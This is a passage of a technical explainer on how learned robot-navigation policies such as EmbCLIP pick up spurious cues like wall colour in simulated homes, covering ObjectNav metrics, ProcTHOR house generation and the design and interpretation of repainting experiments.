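# Spurious visual cues in robot navigation: how room colour, lighting and object placement mislead learned policies

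## How robots learn to navigate in simulated homes

Robot navigation means getting a mobile robot from its current position to where someone wants it to be. For decades most robots did this with a map. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trace vision-based navigation back to the 1980s and to simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot measures the geometry around it, builds a map and tracks its own position on that map. Such a robot can reach a coordinate but has more trouble with a request like "find the bed" in a house it has never entered, because a map of walls and free floor does not show which shape is a bed or which unexplored room is likely to hold one.

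Over the past decade, researchers have turned to learned policies, which are functions that take the robot's camera image and its goal and return the next action. Learning a policy by trial and error takes millions of steps, sometimes billions, which is too many to practise on a physical robot. The training instead happens in a simulator, software that draws the inside of a home as a virtual robot would see it. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) describe the risk that if every kitchen in the simulator has a tiled floor, the policy may learn to head for tiles, a shortcut that fails in a house with wooden kitchen floors.

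### An episode from start to finish

In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), a robot must find a named kind of object in a home for which it has no map. The usual rules come from *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), which presents the recommendations of a working group from several institutions. Hoftijzer and colleagues use a typical version of the task, which is the relevant one for the tests on wall colour.

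Suppose the target is a bed and the house has a kitchen, a living room and a bedroom. The simulator places a virtual robot, modelled on a low-cost research robot called LoCoBot, at a random spot, facing a random direction. The policy receives the target's label and a 224 × 224 pixel colour image from a forward-facing camera. It is called an RGB-only policy because it gets no depth measurements. It picks one of six actions: move ahead (about 25 cm), rotate left or rotate right (about 30 degrees each), look up, look down, or "done". The simulator adds a small random error to each move and turn, as real wheels would, and draws the new view, from which the policy picks its next action. The robot might turn until it sees a doorway, drive through it, find a cooker, then turn round and try the next door.

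The episode ends when the policy chooses "done" or after 500 steps. It succeeds if the policy chooses "done" when the bed is within 1 m and visible, which means inside the camera's field of view and not completely hidden. A robot fails if it stops beside the bed but faces the wardrobe, or if it drives past the bed and never stops.

Some earlier studies had ended an episode as soon as the robot came near the target. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected that a robot could then succeed by stumbling on the goal. Requiring a stop action addresses this problem. It also helps researchers look for shortcuts, because a wrong stop marks a place that the policy treated as the goal.

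The rules vary between benchmarks, and success rates obtained under different rules should not be ranked together. In the challenges run on Habitat, a simulator for scanned buildings, the robot need not face the object when it stops, as long as turning on the spot would bring the object into view. *StopWatch* (2026), an ObjectNav system, keeps the 500-step budget but omits the two camera tilts, leaving four actions. It also lets the robot slide along a wall after a collision. Batra and colleagues had advised against this setting because policies learn to exploit it and then fail on real robots, which stop when they hit something.

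Researchers also study two other tasks. In point-goal navigation (PointNav), the robot must reach a position given as coordinates relative to its start. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) counts an episode as successful if the robot stops within 0.36 m of that position, which is twice the robot's radius. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the robot follows a route described in words, such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink", and succeeds if it ends within a set distance of the place described.

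ObjectNav requires knowledge about objects that PointNav does not. Anderson and colleagues note that the robot needs to know what a refrigerator looks like and where refrigerators tend to be. Knowledge of where objects tend to be is a semantic prior. It is legitimate and necessary, but a policy learns it from the same training images as any accidental regularity of colour or furnishing.

### Success rate, SPL and two ways to report a fall

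The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. It ignores how long the robot wandered, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second score, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}\left(S \times \frac{L}{\max(L, P)}\right)$$

The mean runs over all test episodes. For each episode, $S$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $P$ is the length of the path the robot took. If the shortest path to the bed is 5 m and the robot gets there in 10 m, the episode scores 5/10, or 0.5. If the robot stops in the wrong room in a second episode, that episode scores 0, regardless of path length. Over the two episodes, the success rate is 50% and the SPL is 0.25.

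SPL should be reported with the success rate, because a robot that takes perfect paths but fails half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does a robot that always arrives after travelling twice the necessary distance. In ObjectNav the shortest path runs to the nearest object of the right kind, so a robot that misses a bed in the next room and finds another at the far end of the house succeeds with a low SPL. Turning on the spot does not lower SPL. *StopWatch* argues more fundamentally that the shortest path assumes the robot already knows where the goal is, which a robot that has to search cannot know. It proposes an additional score that replaces the shortest path with the path of an expert exploring the same home. An ObjectNav SPL well below 1 therefore does not by itself indicate a fault. It is more informative to compare one policy's scores before and after a change, using the same layouts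 and starting points.

Papers report changes in success rate in percentage points or as relative percentages, often using both in neighbouring sentences. When Hoftijzer and colleagues changed the wall colour of the room that held the target, their policy's success rate fell from 68% to 30%. This is a fall of 38 percentage points, or a relative fall of 56%, because 38 is 56% of 68. Their text gives the relative figure. A reader who takes "56%" for percentage points will think the policy succeeded only 12% of the time after the change. Readers can avoid this mistake by finding the two success rates and subtracting one from the other.

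### EmbCLIP, the policy behind many of the tests

The policy in that experiment was EmbCLIP, which Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Simple but Effective*. It is old for this field, but simple enough to describe completely.

Its visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers, comes from CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text. CLIP's developers trained both networks on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers, while mismatched images and captions produce dissimilar ones. Khandelwal and colleagues used the image network and froze it, so navigation training never changes its weights.

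At each step, the frozen encoder turns the camera image into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in every cell. A small trainable network reduces these to 32 per cell. The target is given as its number in a fixed list of objects. That number selects another 32 learned numbers, and the policy attaches a copy of them to every cell. Another small network combines image and target into a single list of 1,568 numbers, which goes into a recurrent network. The recurrent network carries a memory of 512 numbers from each step to the next, so the current action can depend on rooms already visited. A last layer converts the memory into a probability for each of the six actions.

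Everything after the encoder learns by reinforcement: the simulator pays a reward at each step, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), who trained an EmbCLIP policy for *ProcTHOR*, a generator of simulated houses, write the reward as

$$r_t = \max\bigl(0,\ \min\Delta_{0:t-1}-\Delta_t\bigr) + s_t - 0.01$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the robot's current distance from the target and $\min\Delta_{0:t-1}$ is the smallest distance it had reached before. The first term pays for getting closer than ever before in the episode. The second, $s_t$, is 10 for a correct stop and 0 otherwise, and the final 0.01 is a charge for every step. Nothing in the sum depends on how the policy located the bed. If green walls lead there as reliably as the look of a bedroom does, both earn the same.

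Training runs differ greatly in size. Deitke and colleagues trained for 423 million steps in 10,000 houses, while Hoftijzer and colleagues used 30 million steps in a deliberately small set of 20 houses. Others adopted EmbCLIP because of its results on benchmarks such as RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments. There it reached 47% success and an SPL of 0.20 from colour images alone, compared with 28% and 0.12 for the best earlier entry. An otherwise identical policy with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reached 34% success.

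The policy described so far is the closed-world version, which can only look for targets on its list. The open-world version instead passes the target's name through CLIP's text encoder, so in principle it can search for anything with a name. It also feeds CLIP's final summary of the image directly to the recurrent network instead of using the 7-by-7 grid. Khandelwal and colleagues trained it on eight kinds of object and tested it on those and four new ones. It succeeded in 17% of episodes with the familiar targets and 8% with the new ones.

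Hoftijzer and colleagues used the closed-world version to measure how much a change of wall colour harms performance, and the open-world version to test a remedy. With the training colours in place, the closed-world policy succeeded in 68% of episodes and the open-world policy in 45%. Changing the target room's colour reduced these rates to 30% and 14% respectively. The closed-world policy lost more in percentage points (38 against 31), but the open-world policy lost a larger share of its original success rate (69% against 56%).

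Most of the policies attracting attention in 2025 and 2026 have a different design. They adapt a large vision-language model, a network already trained to answer questions about images in words, to drive a robot. *LightNav-0* (2026), from the Light Origins Team, starts from a model with about 4 billion parameters. It takes its goal as a sentence and uses one model to search for objects, follow routes and track moving targets. It keeps a compressed history of past camera images, with recent ones in finer detail. It outputs a handful of tokens, the units in which such models write text. Two mark points in the image (somewhere the robot could go, and the target or goal location), and three encode a short path of ten waypoints. The model is trained first on embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about physical space from a robot's point of view, then by supervised fine-tuning on navigation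 examples, and finally by reinforcement learning. Such a model has learned far more about homes than EmbCLIP could from its simulator, which might weaken an accidental cue or introduce new ones. Results on EmbCLIP cannot show whether either happens, so each new policy needs its own test.

### Scanned homes and composed homes

How much a tester can change in a simulated home depends on how the home was made. Some are scans of real buildings. Matterport3D, the best-known collection, holds 90 of these, mostly homes but also offices and churches. Specialised cameras recorded each interior, and software stitched the images into a 3D model. Batra and colleagues preferred scans for ObjectNav because they have real sizes, layouts and clutter. But scans are hard to alter, because the wall, its colour and the light on it that day are all captured in the same photographs. A tester can choose the robot's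 starting point, camera and target, and some teams have added scanned objects to the rooms, but repainting a wall or moving a sofa that was scanned with the room means editing the model or the images. Hoftijzer and colleagues judge that editing individual images with generative models is slow, expensive and prone to error.

The other kind is a home composed of separate 3D models. AI2-THOR began as 120 single rooms built by artists, in which a program can move objects and change their state. ProcTHOR extends it with whole houses that an algorithm puts together; Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 in an hour on one workstation, whereas ten houses made by hand took professional artists about 320 hours. In a ProcTHOR house the experimenter can set nearly everything that the later tests need:

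- the walls, from 40 paint colours and 122 textures such as brick and tile, and the floors, from 55 materials
- the colour, strength and position of the lamps, and the daylight, from midday to dusk
- the choice, colour and position of the furniture and smaller objects

A simulator's default settings are worth checking before any test, because they may already contain correlations. ProcTHOR picks wall materials without regard to room type, so wall colour normally carries no information about where the bed is, and an experimenter who wants that correlation has to add it. But ProcTHOR does link objects to rooms. It gives each object type a weight from 0 to 3 for each room type, such as 0 for a fridge in a bathroom and 3 for a bed in a bedroom. Deitke and colleagues did this deliberately, hypothesising that if a toilet could be in any room, searches would take much longer and training would be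 less efficient. A policy trained in these houses is therefore exposed to a strong link between objects and rooms even if nobody adds a bias. In other generators, lighting may also be linked to room type. *HomeWorld* (2026) uses rules based on a room's layout to place secondary lamps and set their brightness and colour temperature, so the lighting could indicate the type of room.

Composed homes let a tester change one feature and keep the rest fixed, while scanned homes look more like the places where robots will work. Neither fully reproduces a real house. Wang and colleagues ran one RGB-only vision-and-language navigation method on a physical robot in ten real scenes, and its success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22%. Motor noise, obstacles and unfamiliar appearance could all have contributed.

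### Training scenes and unseen scenes

A policy that practises for millions of steps in the same few houses can memorise them. Researchers therefore divide the simulated homes into three sets. The policy learns in the training scenes. Researchers use the validation scenes to make decisions during development, such as which saved copy of the policy to keep, and the test scenes to measure the final score. Matterport3D has 61, 11 and 18 buildings in the three sets, and the ProcTHOR collection has 10,000, 1,000 and 1,000 houses. A home outside the training set is called an unseen scene, and policies can do much worse there. For example, open-world EmbCLIP succeeded in 45% of episodes in its training scenes and, with the same kinds of target, in 17% in validation scenes.

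"Unseen" test homes vary in how much is new. RoboTHOR's evaluation scenes have new wall layouts and new objects, such as mugs the policy has never encountered. ProcTHOR reserves some furniture for its validation and test houses, but only for types of object with more than five models; the rest may appear in any house. Hoftijzer and colleagues used new layouts but kept every object identical between training and test, so that their test conditions differed only in wall colour. Batra and colleagues recommend that training and test homes come from the same distribution of buildings. That is sensible for measuring navigation skill, but an unseen home can then repeat the training homes' accidental correlations, and a policy that relies on them will still score well.

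## Deciding whether a visual cue is spurious

Every home contains correlations between how it looks and where things are, and a robot needs to use some of them to search efficiently. A tester therefore has to decide which correlations a policy may use before measuring whether it uses the others. A formal definition helps, but part of the decision still requires judgement.

### A definition with two conditions

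Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define shortcut learning for robot arms that follow written instructions. They treat each observation $x$ as the product of separate factors, such as the objects, their positions, the background, the camera angle and the instruction. The factors that causally influence the correct action $y$ form the set $u$, and all the others form $v$. A shortcut can arise when the two sets are dependent in the training data:

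$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

The policy $\pi$ has learned a shortcut if it uses $v$, so that its action given the whole observation differs from its action given $u$ alone:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \neq \pi(y \mid u)$$

Anyone with access to the training homes can check for dependence by counting, but counting doesn't show whether the policy uses $v$. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes the ideal as $P(a \mid u,v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $a$ is the action. With the relevant factors $u$ fixed, changing an irrelevant factor $v$ should not change the action's probabilities. Repainting a wall in a composed home tests whether this holds.

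The definition comes from imitation learning, where $y$ is the demonstrator's action. EmbCLIP learns from reward instead of a demonstrator, so for policies like it, $y$ has to mean an action that leads towards the target.

Suppose every training house consists of a red kitchen, a green bedroom and a blue living room. A room picked at random has a 1/3 probability of being a kitchen and a 1/3 probability of having red walls. If room type and colour were independent, the probability of picking a red kitchen would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but in these houses it is 1/3. Knowing that the walls are red raises the probability that the room is a kitchen from 1/3 to 1.

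Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor in bits, and $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other, as in the three-colour houses. If only 80% of kitchens were red, with the rest split evenly between green and blue, and the other rooms followed the same pattern, the score would be about 0.42.

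A visual cue can mislead a policy even when it doesn't always accompany the same action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The two motions were equally common in the training data, but each was more common with one background colour. When the arm was tested against the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls, it often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The arm succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the training data.

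### Why training favours the colour

In the three-colour houses, recognising a kitchen by its wall colour earns the same reward as recognising it by its objects, apart from the penalty of 0.01 per step, which slightly favours colour. A robot can see the walls from the doorway, but it may have to enter and turn before it sees an object that identifies the room. A full turn takes twelve rotations of 30 degrees and adds a penalty of 0.12. This is small compared with the reward of 10 for a correct stop, but a robot that uses colour avoids it at every wrong room and is less likely to run out of steps.

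Ease of learning probably matters more. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition*, a shortcut arises when $v$ is easier to learn than $u$, even if $u$ predicts the correct action better. Xing and colleagues offer a reason based on a linear model that starts with all weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on squared error. The first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its factor and the correct action, so a factor that varies over a wider range gets a larger adjustment.

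For example, suppose the correct action is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn. In every training example, both factors have the same sign as the correct action, but $u$ is ±1 and $v$ is ±3. The weight on $v$ grows three times as fast, and training ends with a weight of 0.1 on $u$ and 0.3 on $v$. For a right turn, the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so nine-tenths of it comes from $v$. If a tester reverses $v$, the output becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the robot turns the wrong way. If the tester sets $v$ to zero, the output is 0.1, which is weak but still correct.

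A painted wall fills far more of the image than a kettle does, so colour plausibly corresponds to $v$ here. But EmbCLIP is not linear and does not learn from labelled turns, so only a test on the policy itself can show that it follows colour.

### Semantic priors and shortcuts

Hoftijzer and colleagues contrast the tiled-floor shortcut with a useful semantic prior, that fridges are in kitchens. The formal definition does not obviously separate the two, although most people would accept the contrast. The correct route depends on where the fridge is, so if someone moves it to the bedroom, the robot should go there. Room type and floor tiles are both indirect evidence of where the fridge is when the robot cannot yet see it.

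The usual statistical definition does not settle whether a cue is spurious either. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, describes them as coincidental or confounded by an external variable. Tiles and fridges fit this definition, since both are there because people cook in the room. But a confounded correlation can be dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but a model could still predict the tide fairly well from the light.

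One response is that all priors are correlations and differ only in how widely they hold. Bell and Wang's findings lend this some support. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined, only 12 (4%) treated spuriousness as a question of causation. More objected that a correlation would not generalise (44%), was not relevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or would not be used by a person (18%), and some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang argue that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developer intends and where the model has to work. No correlation holds in every setting, so requiring one to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious, and researchers rarely specify which settings they mean. On this view, the kitchen rule is a good prior for family homes but a poor one for student housing with fridges in the bedrooms, and the tile rule would be sound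 on an estate where the builder tiled only the kitchens.

Some correlations hold widely because they reflect a causal relationship. On a common account, which Bell and Wang also describe, a relationship is causal if changing one thing changes the other. If a family replaces its kitchen tiles with wood, the fridge stays where it is. If the family turns a spare bedroom into the kitchen, the fridge moves too, because people keep fridges where they cook. Changes that residents actually make can therefore break the link between tiles and kitchens but leave fridges in kitchens. This is a reason to distrust tiles as a sign of a kitchen, even if they have been reliable in every home sampled so far.

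The reply is persuasive about why the two rules differ, but the kitchen rule still fails in student housing. A tester still has to write down which homes the robot is meant for, then check whether each cue's link with the target holds in those homes and whether redecorating would break it. Repainting simulated walls shows which cues a policy uses, but not whether those cues are reliable in real homes.

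ProcTHOR's treatment of small objects is a harder case. The generator always places a pen on something larger, such as a desk, and never directly on the floor. Hoftijzer and colleagues point out that a policy might learn to approach a pen only when it is on such a piece of furniture, and fail when it is on the living-room floor. The correlation seems reasonable, since people write at desks and pens are usually found there, whatever the room's decor. The problem is that ProcTHOR makes it hold without exception.

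A learned association between pens and desks can be a prior or a shortcut, depending on how the policy uses it. Searching the desks first is a sensible use of a prior, but driving past a pen in full view on the carpet is a shortcut. During a search, the robot has to rely on indirect evidence while the target is out of sight, so the condition $P(a \mid u,v) = P(a \mid u)$ applies once the target is clearly visible. The furniture under the target should then no longer affect the action, which a tester can check by putting the pen on the floor in front of the robot.

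### How correlations get into simulated homes

Some spurious cues arise by chance when there are few training houses. If a visual detail, such as a skirting board or a shiny door handle, has a 50% chance of appearing in any given room, the probability that it appears in all three kitchens and none of the three bedrooms in three houses is 1/64. Among 200 such details, about three would separate kitchens from bedrooms perfectly. With 20 houses, the probability for each detail falls below one in a trillion. Real details are not independent of each other, so coincidences will be more common than this, but they become rarer as varied houses are added.

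Generating more houses does not remove a spurious cue that comes from a placement rule. If a generator always puts pens on furniture, the pattern will be the same in 10,000 houses as in ten. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robot policies that follow verbal instructions, notes that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it introduces the relevant variation. Reused materials and object models have a similar effect. If a library holds only a few toilets, their exact shape and glaze can identify bathrooms in both the training and test houses. The designers may not notice any of these cues. Hoftijzer and colleagues mention biases that people can hardly see, such as fine statistical regularities in textures.

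Pooling datasets can also create correlations that none of them contains on its own. Suppose one set of scanned homes has white walls and episodes whose targets are mostly beds, while another has brick walls and mostly sofas as targets. Wall and target are unrelated within each set, but white walls predict beds in the pooled data, and a policy could rely less on the requested target and more on the walls.

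### The study of diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues studied this problem in manipulation rather than navigation. They analysed 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recorded robot-arm episodes. Scenes looked much alike within each sub-dataset but different across sub-datasets, and only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one. When the researchers asked three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task from a different sub-dataset.

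Their mathematical account takes two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of $u$ or $v$, with the factors independent inside each. Pooling them gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$, the measure of diversity, is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two sub-datasets. If each contains one task and one background, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is complete. If each contains four equally common tasks and four equally common backgrounds, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the score falls to 1/3.

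A second formula in the paper sets an upper limit on the correlation when the sub-datasets overlap, and the limit reaches zero once both contain all the same values. This limit is too low, because a correlation can remain if those values occur in different proportions. Suppose 90% of episodes in one set have kitchen objects as targets and 90% of its homes have tiled floors, while both figures are 10% in the other set, and the two features are independent within each set. If the sets are the same size, kitchen targets and tiled floors occur together in 41% of the pooled episodes, compared with the 25% expected if they were independent. Sub-datasets therefore need to match in the proportions of their values as well as in which values they contain.

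The experiments do not depend on that formula. In simulation, the researchers trained an arm to put a bowl on a plate, using 200 demonstrations for each starting position of the bowl. Each of the two sub-datasets paired a different set of bowl positions with a different range of camera angles, and the test swapped the pairings. Three policies at first relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. They began to have some success as the researchers widened the range of angles within each sub-dataset or brought the two ranges closer together. More varied bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions in words, but not the one that used only images.

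Extra variety could also do harm. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but let no two tasks share one, one policy's success in the swapped test dropped to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a task. The equivalent in navigation would be to paint ten houses in ten colours and give each house its own target object, which never changes.

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from a different camera. People watched the test videos and scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly reached for the object that had been filmed from the same camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the requested task, even if it failed.

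| Training data | Mean shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object gave the two sub-datasets something in common, and the shortcut disappeared. However, the experiment had only ten trials per condition and did not compare this change with adding the same amount of data that kept the old pairings. The result also does not transfer directly to navigation, where the camera moves constantly and a fixed angle cannot mark a task. The colours or furnishings of a home are the more likely equivalent. Changing the data may not be the only remedy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that shaping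 the policy's internal representation during training also reduces shortcut learning in manipulation.

### Three explanations for a fall in success

If a robot finds the fridge less often after a tester changes how a house looks, the drop can have at least three causes. The new images may carry less information. In a dim kitchen, for example, a fridge and a tall cupboard can look so alike that no policy could tell which is which. Or the images may be clear to a person but unfamiliar to the policy, so the visual encoder produces numbers unlike any from training and the rest of the policy responds erratically. Or the policy may follow a cue to the wrong place, such as a bedroom that is now red. The success rate falls in all three cases, so to tell them apart the tester has to look at where the robot goes and stops.

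| Explanation | Typical behaviour | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Less information | Long searches; the robot passes the fridge without stopping | See whether a person or a separate object detector can find the fridge in the same images |
| Unfamiliar image | Errors of many kinds, in no particular room | Make an equally unfamiliar change to something that never predicted the target |
| Cue in the wrong place | The robot goes to the room with the cue and stops there | Move the cue to another room and see whether the errors move with it |

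Deceptive changes give clearer evidence that a policy relies on a cue than nondeceptive changes do. A nondeceptive change removes the learned cue. A policy that depended on red walls may then wander through the whole house, but an unfamiliar image could also cause this. A deceptive change puts the red walls in the wrong room, and only reliance on the cue predicts that the robot will favour that room. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, the journal version of their wall-colour study, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) found shorter episodes after deceptive changes than after nondeceptive ones. One would expect this if the robot drove straight to the wrong room and stopped.

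Where the robot stops is stronger evidence than short episodes alone, because a policy that isn't following the cue might also stop early. In a three-room house, a robot that stops in wrong rooms at random should divide its errors about evenly between the two wrong rooms. If 25 of 30 wrong stops are in the room with the learned colour, random stopping would produce a split that uneven only about once in 6,000 tests. The rooms may differ in size or in distance from the start, though, so the tester should also count wrong stops in the same layouts with the original colours. The scoring method of Xing and colleagues is easy to adapt so that a robot scores 1 if it heads for the room with the cue and 0 if it enters the correct room but fails to stop at the fridge. The success rate counts both episodes as failures.

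## Testing whether a policy follows room colour

To test for reliance on wall colour, Hoftijzer and colleagues trained EmbCLIP in simulated houses where wall colour always identified the type of room. They then repainted the walls and measured how often the policy still found its targets. Most steps of the procedure rule out some other explanation for a fall in success, though anyone repeating it could improve a few of them with little extra work.

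### Building the houses

The team started from ProcTHOR's 10,000 generated houses and kept only the three-room houses with a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room. They chose three kinds of target for each room: a fridge, a kettle and an apple for the kitchen; a sofa, a television and a newspaper for the living room; and a bed, a dresser and an alarm clock for the bedroom.

All nine targets are common in ProcTHOR and clearly belong in one type of room, but they differ in size. A robot can recognise a fridge from the doorway but may have to cross the room to see an apple, so a clue about which room to enter probably helps more when the target is small. The published scores average over all nine targets, which hides any such difference. A repeat of the experiment should report each target's score separately.

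Each house had exactly one of each target, in the expected room. The team picked houses that had at least one of each and deleted any extras by hand. An extra apple in the living room would have weakened the test. During training, the policy would sometimes have earned its reward in a room of the wrong colour, and during testing, a robot that followed the wrong colour could still have succeeded.

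The team next made the houses look more alike. They used a single 3D model for each type of object, so every chair was identical across the houses, and the doors matched too. All kitchens shared one floor material and one ceiling material, as did all bedrooms and all living rooms. The team also removed windows and wall decorations, which vary from room to room and cover part of the paint. Floor plans and furniture positions still differed between houses.

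Using identical furniture kept other changes out of the comparison, but it also made the objects as easy as possible to recognise. The fridge in a test kitchen was the same model as the fridge in every training kitchen. The policy could have told the rooms apart by their contents, which makes any reliance on paint more striking. If kitchens had a different floor from bedrooms, the floor was a second reliable sign of room type, and it did not change with the walls. The results would then understate how much the policy depended on the room's surfaces as a whole.

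Finally, the team painted every living room blue, every kitchen red and every bedroom green. They trained the policy in 20 of these houses, drawing one of the nine targets at random for each episode. They validated it every 200,000 frames and reported results for the saved copy with the highest SPL. Anyone repeating this step should check the colours of the validation houses, because if they match the training colours, choosing by SPL favours the copies that use room colour best.

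### Repainting none, one, two or three rooms

All four test sets used the same five floor plans, none of which occurred in training, so the policy could not succeed by remembering where the fridge stood. The first set kept the training colours and gave the reference score. In the second, the team repainted only the room that held the target, which was the kitchen for a fridge and the bedroom for a bed. They repainted that room and one other in the third set, and all three rooms in the fourth.

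The new colours came from the same palette of three, so a kitchen could turn green or blue but never yellow. This is a sensible precaution, because the encoder then receives only new pairings of colours and rooms, and no colour that was absent from training. However, a green kitchen not only lacks the usual kitchen colour but also has the colour of a bedroom, and a policy that searches by colour may have learned to leave green rooms when its target is a fridge. Painting the kitchen yellow would remove the kitchen colour without adding that of another room, but yellow would be unfamiliar, so the best design includes both versions and compares them.

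Each test set had 1,080 episodes, spread evenly over layouts, recolourings and targets. With no rooms repainted, there were five houses with 216 episodes each, or 24 per target. With one room repainted, there were two possible new colours, which gave ten painted houses for each target, with 12 episodes in each.

That is plenty to make luck in single episodes unimportant. If the episodes were independent, the standard error on a success rate of 68% would be

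$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{1080}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between two test sets would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. But the episodes are not fully independent. They share five layouts and one trained policy, and running more of them does nothing about the uncertainty from either.

### The fall in success

Repainting the target's room, with nothing else changed, cut the closed-world policy's success rate from 68% to 30% and its SPL from 0.39 to 0.13. The 38-point drop in success is far outside the sampling error.

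Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes, which fell from about 0.57 to about 0.43. So even when the robot still found the fridge, it tended to take a longer route, as one would expect if it tried other rooms first.

Average success fell further as the team repainted more rooms. Deceptive changes lowered success and SPL more than several nondeceptive changes combined, and left the robot further from its target at the end.

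Hoftijzer and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned a shortcut, and they call the deceptive changes the root cause of the decline. But deceptive changes cannot explain the 38-point fall, which occurred when only the kitchen changed colour. No other room turned red, so the change was nondeceptive, and the fall could come from unfamiliar images as well as from a shortcut.

A further test set would help to separate the two explanations. In all the repainted houses, the target's room changed before any other room did. In the new set, the robot would look for a fridge in houses where the kitchen stays red and only the bedroom changes, from green to blue. A policy that follows red should succeed almost as often as before, whereas a policy that copes poorly with unfamiliar pairings of room and colour should succeed less often when it passes the blue bedroom. This test would require 1,080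 more episodes but no more training.

### Why episode length matters

Episode length distinguishes a lost robot from a misled one, because only the misled robot stops early. For example, a lost robot may search every room for 500 steps, while a misled one may drive into the wrong room and stop after 60. Success rate and SPL are zero in both cases. Remaining distance is little better, since both robots can end up far from the fridge.

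Deceptive changes shortened episodes even though fewer of them succeeded, which is hard to explain by general confusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful search takes 100 steps and a failed one runs to the limit of 500. The average episode lasts 380 steps at 30% success and 440 at 15%. If the deceptive changes only made more searches run to the limit, the average would rise. Instead it fell, so many of the failed searches must have ended early, which happens only when the policy chooses "done".

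The paper also shows example paths from two starting points, with the bed as the target. When the living room is green, the robot goes there, stops on seeing the sofa and never looks in the bedroom. When no room is green, it covers much of the house before failing. The policy had seen this same sofa throughout training, so colour may have affected what it accepted as its target as well as where it looked.

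These paths are two chosen examples, and Hoftijzer and colleagues call their explanation of the short episodes a conjecture. The simulator records the robot's final position, so they had the data to check it. A repeat experiment should report how many wrong stops fell in each room. In the same project, a room-type classifier trained on CLIP's image features also followed wall colour, which is support of a different kind.

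### Counting the deceptive recolourings

Part of the decline from one repainted room to three comes from the mixture of episodes, rather than from each extra repainted room further reducing performance. The published description does not give the share of deceptive recolourings in each test set, but that share follows from two rules: a repainted room takes either of the two colours it did not have in training, and rooms may share a colour.

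When the target is a fridge, the learned colour is red. If only the kitchen changes, it becomes green or blue, while the bedroom and living room keep their own colours. No room is then red, so neither recolouring is deceptive.

If the kitchen and one other room change colour, there are eight recolourings, because there are two choices for the other room and two new colours for each room. One of the other room's new colours is always red, so four of the eight recolourings are deceptive.

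If all three rooms change, there are again 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 recolourings. A recolouring is nondeceptive only if the bedroom is blue and the living room is green. The kitchen can be green or blue, so two recolourings are nondeceptive and the other six are deceptive.

| Rooms repainted | Possible recolourings | Deceptive | Deceptive episodes out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
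| 2 | 8 | 4 (half) | 540 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 (three quarters) | 810 |

The episode counts assume that episodes are spread evenly across all combinations of recolouring, layout and target. The totals are consistent with this, since eight recolourings, five layouts and nine targets make 360 combinations, with exactly three episodes each. If the team had always repainted the same second room, the two-room set would contain four recolourings, and half would still be deceptive.

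The average success rate in a test set is therefore

$$\bar S = d\,S_{\text{dec}} + (1-d)\,S_{\text{non}}$$

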